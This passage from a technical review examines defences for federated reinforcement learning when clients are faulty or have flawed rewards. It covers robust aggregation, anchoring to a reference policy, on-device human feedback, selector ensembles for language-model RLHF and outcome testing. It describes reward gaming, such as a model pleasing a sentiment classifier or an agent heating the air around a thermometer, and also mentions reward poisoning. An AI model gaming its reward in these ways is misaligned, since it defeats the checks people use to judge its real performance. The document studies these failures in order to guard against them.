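Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, prove results for a whole family of robust rules. Suppose that at most $f$ of $N$ clients are faulty, with $f<N/2$. A rule $F$ belongs to the family if, for every group $G$ of $N-f$ clients,

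$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_N)-\bar x_G\|\;\le\;\lambda\max_{i,j\in G}\|x_i-x_j\|,$$

where $x_i$ is client $i$'s update and $\bar x_G$ is the group's mean. The honest clients form one such group, so the result can be wrong by at most $\lambda$ times the largest difference between two honest clients. No rule can tolerate $f\ge N/2$.

The definition also forces these rules to discard unusual clients. If four of five updates are identical and $f=1$, the right-hand side is zero for those four, so the rule must return their common update whatever the fifth client sends.

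The constant $\lambda$ depends on the rule. With ten clients, three of them faulty, and a network of more than 28 parameters, $\lambda$ is 2.3 for the trimmed mean, 3.8 for the median, and 0.86 for minimum diameter averaging. This last rule averages the $N-f$ updates that lie closest together, but finding those updates is NP-hard.

In Ganesh and colleagues' algorithm, each client sends a gradient estimate that reuses information from earlier rounds to reduce noise. The server combines the estimates with a robust rule and takes one step. All clients act in copies of the same environment, so the honest estimates converge on the same gradient and the faulty clients' room for harm shrinks with them. After $T$ rounds the gap to the optimum is of order

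$$\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{NT}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log T}{T}},$$

plus a constant if the policy class cannot represent the best policy. The first term is ordinary sampling noise, and the second is the price of the faulty clients. With the better rules, the samples needed per client grow by a factor of about $1+f^2/N$, ignoring logarithms. For 100 clients, ten faulty ones double the requirement and thirty multiply it by ten. Even then, each client needs only about a tenth of what it would need alone.

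If honest clients have different environments, their gradients keep differing however much data they collect. The second term would then level off at a heterogeneity floor proportional to $\lambda$. This follows from the definition, but Ganesh and colleagues do not analyse this case and name differing agents as future work.

Tests of the algorithm used ten clients, three of them faulty, on two balancing tasks. On the easier task, all six robust aggregation rules reached the maximum return. On the harder one, all six beat plain averaging, but only minimum diameter averaging reached the maximum against all three kinds of fault. Clients that acted at random and then computed their updates normally were harder to filter out than clients that sent corrupted numbers. A client with a flawed reward probably resembles the first kind, because its update is also a normally computed gradient.

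### Robust Q-learning

*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for Q-learning. Between communications, each client keeps the server's Q-table fixed and averages many samples of the Q-learning target for each state-action pair. The server then takes a trimmed mean of these averages for each pair and updates the table once.

If a fraction $\varepsilon<1/2$ of the clients is faulty and each collects $T$ samples, the largest error in the table is of order

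$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu NT}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\nu T}},$$

up to logarithms and factors in the discount, where $\nu$ is how often a client visits its least-visited pair. More clients reduce only the first term. With 10% of clients faulty, going from 100 clients to 10,000 divides the first term by ten and leaves the second as it was. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt T$.

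The method needs only about $\log(NT)/(1-\gamma)$ rounds of communication. It also skips local updates, which removes the client drift that could otherwise hide a faulty client among honest ones. But all clients again share one environment, so the theorem does not cover houses that lose heat at different rates.

An extension lets each client visit only part of the environment. It requires that fewer than half of the clients visiting each state-action pair be faulty. In the earlier example of a storeroom that only one robot can enter, this condition fails if that robot's reward is faulty, because no other client has data from the storeroom to check it against.

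### Hostile clients and honest clients with flawed rewards

Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) show in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* that participants who deliberately corrupt rewards can lower the shared policy's performance in a range of environments. Most misspecified rewards, however, are accidental. The client follows the protocol and reports its results truthfully, but its designer made a mistake in specifying the reward.

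The robustness theorems allow a faulty client to upload anything, so they also cover honest mistakes. Ganesh and colleagues list inaccurate training data among the causes of faults. Whether the guarantee helps depends on how the mistakes are spread across clients.

| Reward errors | Does the guarantee apply to the true reward? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than half the clients have flawed rewards, and the rest share one environment and the true reward | Yes |
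| As above, but the sound clients' environments differ | No, the theorems assume identical environments |
| Every client has a different flaw | No, because no client counts as sound |
| All clients share one flaw | No, the policy converges to the optimum of the flawed reward |

Robust rules may still help in the third case. If each of the ten clients has its own exploit, every exploit has a median value of 0 and the task has a median value of 1, so the server's policy does the task. Unlike averaging, taking the median works however large the errors are, because the policy will follow an exploit only if at least five of the ten clients overvalue it.

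The median does worse than the mean when only a minority of designers remembered a penalty. Suppose seven of ten rewards give a behaviour 5 points, while the other three also count the damage it does and give it −50. The mean is −11.5, so a policy that maximises the mean avoids the behaviour. The median is 5, so a policy that maximises the median chooses it over the task. Forgotten penalties are probably a common mistake in hand-written rewards, so this is a serious weakness.

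It makes sense for a server to exclude a hostile client permanently, but a client with a flawed reward still has useful data about its environment. Maity and Mitra's method could keep much of that data. Because clients take the value of the next state from the server's table, a reward error distorts only the entries where the reward is wrong, and the trimmed mean can still use the client's other entries. If the client ran many local Q-learning steps instead, the error would spread to every state that leads to those with the wrong reward.

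Fang and colleagues propose another defence that limits how far a fault can spread. The server divides clients into fixed groups, and each group trains its own policy. At deployment, the policies vote on each action, or the system takes a kind of median if actions are continuous. With five groups, two faulty clients can spoil at most two policies, so the other three still decide the vote if they agree. In tests on three control tasks, the ensemble under attack received about as much reward as plain averaging did without an attack. However, each policy learns from fewer clients.

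Voting, like the median, compares clients with one another, so it cannot reveal an error that most clients share. To detect such an error, the server needs information from outside the proxy.

### Anchoring every client to a reference policy

One source of such information is a policy that people already trust, such as the existing heating schedule. The server could send this policy to every client, and each client would add a penalty for departing from it. One option is the chi-squared penalty on occupancy that Laidlaw and colleagues use for single agents.

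FedKL and FedProx also use an anchor, but it is the latest shared policy, which changes every round. Suppose the proxy reward rises by one point for every degree the bedroom's night-time temperature falls, and the penalty is $5x^2$ for a change of $x$ degrees from the anchor. The best change is then 0.1 degrees from the anchor. With the latest shared policy as the anchor, the bedroom gets 0.1 degrees colder every round and is 5 degrees colder after 50 rounds, whereas a fixed reference policy would keep the total drop at 0.1 degrees.

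The evidence that a fixed anchor limits gaming comes from single agents, where the chi-squared penalty recovered most of the lost true reward in some simulations and little in others. In a federation, keeping each client close to the reference does not guarantee that the average of their networks stays close. Clients could check whether it does by running the averaged policy at the start of the next round.

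The penalty exposes little private information, because the server sends the reference policy to the clients and each client can compute its penalty locally. The client must measure how the reference policy behaves in its own environment, so it may have to run that policy for a while first.

The main difficulty is finding one reference that suits every client. A schedule that holds 20 °C all week is reasonable for a family home, but it would penalise a weekend cottage for saving energy while empty. If the designer gives each client its own reference instead, somebody has to check each one. An anchor also preserves any flaws in the reference.

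### Human feedback that stays on the device

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, let each client correct its own reward with human feedback:

$$r_c(s,a)=r_c^0(s,a)+w\,H_c(s,a).$$

Here $r_c^0$ is the original reward, $H_c$ is a score based on what the client's user says, and $w$ is that score's weight. Clients train on the combined reward, and the server averages their policy updates as usual.

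The weight $w$ on user feedback must be large enough that the task earns more total reward than the exploit. Suppose that all ten clients' rewards give the exploit 5 and the task 1, and that users score the exploit −1 and the task +1. The total is then $5-w$ for the exploit and $1+w$ for the task, so $w$ must exceed 2. If only one of the ten households gives feedback, averaging divides its influence by ten, just as it would an error in one client's reward, and $w$ must exceed 20.

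Fan and colleagues prove a convergence bound with three terms. The first shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the second shrinks as the number of clients grows. The third is proportional to $w$ times the largest possible feedback score and does not shrink with either. The guarantee therefore weakens as $w$ gives more weight to people's judgments, although those judgments may be the only information about the true reward. The bound also applies to return on the combined reward, which may still contain the exploit.

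The theorem's bound also seems to leave out client drift. In the earlier quadratic example with curvatures 1 and 4, the theorem's step size for ten local steps is 0.025. With that step size, training settles at 0.744 instead of 0.8, however many clients of the two types take part. But with no feedback, the bound goes to zero as rounds and clients increase, so by this reference's calculation it cannot be right for clients that differ in this way.

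The experiments show that the system can learn, but not that it limits gaming. In the first, ten clients predicted whether a user would rate a film highly, and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds. The model ranked films much better for some users than for others, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.61. In the second, five clients trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, and the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in a single run.

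Both experiments used a program to simulate human feedback. In the second, the program was a sentiment classifier, a proxy that a model could game. The paper reports success as a higher score on a reward that includes this classifier. Testing for gaming would require human readers, or at least a second measure that the model never trained on.

Feedback can stay on the device, but the policy updates may still reveal something about that feedback. Fan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy, which masks individual contributions with random noise. A more basic problem is that people can report only what they notice. A family that sleeps through a cold night may not complain, so the controller is trained as if nothing was wrong.

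### Several selectors trained by different groups

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use federated learning to model clients' judgments instead of to train the policy. Each client chooses the better of two answers to its own questions and trains a selector, a network that predicts such choices. In their simpler method, FedBis, the server averages the clients' selectors into one. The server then generates pairs of answers to its own questions, uses the selector to label the better answer in each pair, and trains a language model on the labels.

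A language model could learn to please a single selector without giving better answers. FedBiscuit therefore trains several:

1. The server trains an odd number of selectors one after another, each with randomly chosen clients.
2. It sends all the selectors to all the clients, and each client reports how badly each one predicts its held-out choices.
3. The server assigns each client to a selector that fits it well, while keeping the groups equal in size.
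4. Each group trains its own selector, and the server repeats the grouping from time to time.
5. The selectors label the server's answer pairs by majority vote.

If each selector were wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the others, a majority vote of three would be wrong on 10.4% and a majority vote of five on 5.8%. If all of them preferred the same empty but confident answer, the vote would still select that answer.

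Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, using judgments from 53 clients. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the model's summary to one written by a human. Before this training, the rates were 67.3% for Gemma-2B and 76.8% for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Language model | Selector network | One selector | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Qwen-2 0.5B | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
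| Gemma-2B | Gemma 2B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 7B | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen-2 0.5B | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma 2B | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2 7B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Every version improved on the original model, but the single selector won four of the six comparisons, and five selectors did worse than three in all six. One likely reason is that splitting the clients leaves each selector with less training. With five selectors, the first stage alone takes up 250 of the 500 rounds. Wu and colleagues add that the people who judged the summaries met regularly to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for the groups to capture.

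A second task, question answering, had 200 clients with more varied data. Using several selectors gave the best result in five of six comparisons, but by less than half a percentage point, with reported uncertainties of about 0.3 points. All the win rates were low because the opponent was GPT-4. The highest was 5.6%, compared with 4.8% for the same model before training.

Neither task measures reward gaming directly. That would require training the language model for longer and checking whether the selectors' approval keeps rising while an independent judge's falls. Wu and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so their results would not show such a decline late in training.

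FedBiscuit also reveals some private information. Clients don't share their choices, but the server receives figures on how well each selector predicts each client's preferences, and these show which clients have similar preferences. Secure aggregation can hide the selector updates, but the grouping step needs those figures for each client separately.

Majority voting does not correct errors that all the selectors share. The selectors start from the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles resist gaming better when their members are pretrained separately. Like the median, majority voting can also overrule a minority that has detected a real problem.

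### Testing the averaged policy on real outcomes

The most direct check is to measure something that no client trained on. In the heating example, a cheap bedroom thermometer would be enough. When the faulty motion sensor leads the controllers to switch off overnight, the proxy return rises, but the thermometers read 18.5 °C and 14.5 °C by morning, a failure large enough to detect in one night.

Smaller failures need more data. *Federated Agent Optimization* proposes a test for deciding whether a client should adopt something it receives from the federation. The client measures real outcomes on held-out tasks, scored from 0 to 1, and accepts the change only if the average gain is at least $2e$, where

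$$e=\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of held-out tasks, $m$ the number of changes tested and $\eta$ the accepted risk of ending up worse off. The paper proves this guarantee but reports no experiment with it.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many outcomes are needed to test an averaged policy. Testing one candidate policy with $e = 0.05$ and a 5% risk takes 877 outcomes, and the policy still has to improve the score by 0.1 to pass. A single house that records one outcome a night would need about two and a half years to collect them, while fifty houses could pool enough in 18 nights. Testing 100 successive policies on the same held-out outcomes would require about 14,600 outcomes, or 292 nights for the fifty houses.

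These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if outcomes were independent, but a cold spell affects all the houses at once. Pooling also tests average performance across houses, so a policy could pass while failing badly in a few of them.

Pooling suits secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum of the scores. The sum could show that bedrooms are getting colder without revealing whose. To identify which houses to inspect, a household would have to look at its own result and agree to share it.

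An outcome test also works only if the outcome isn't used in training. If the designer adds the thermometer reading to the reward, the agent may learn to heat the air around the thermometer, and the test then needs a different measure. Choosing among many policies by their test scores weakens the test in the same way, but less.

Finally, testing a policy in real homes exposes the residents to any harm it causes. A designer can limit the harm by starting with a few volunteers, but their houses should vary. Switching the heating off overnight does about three times as much harm in the draughty house as in the sealed one, so a trial in sealed houses alone would miss most of the damage.
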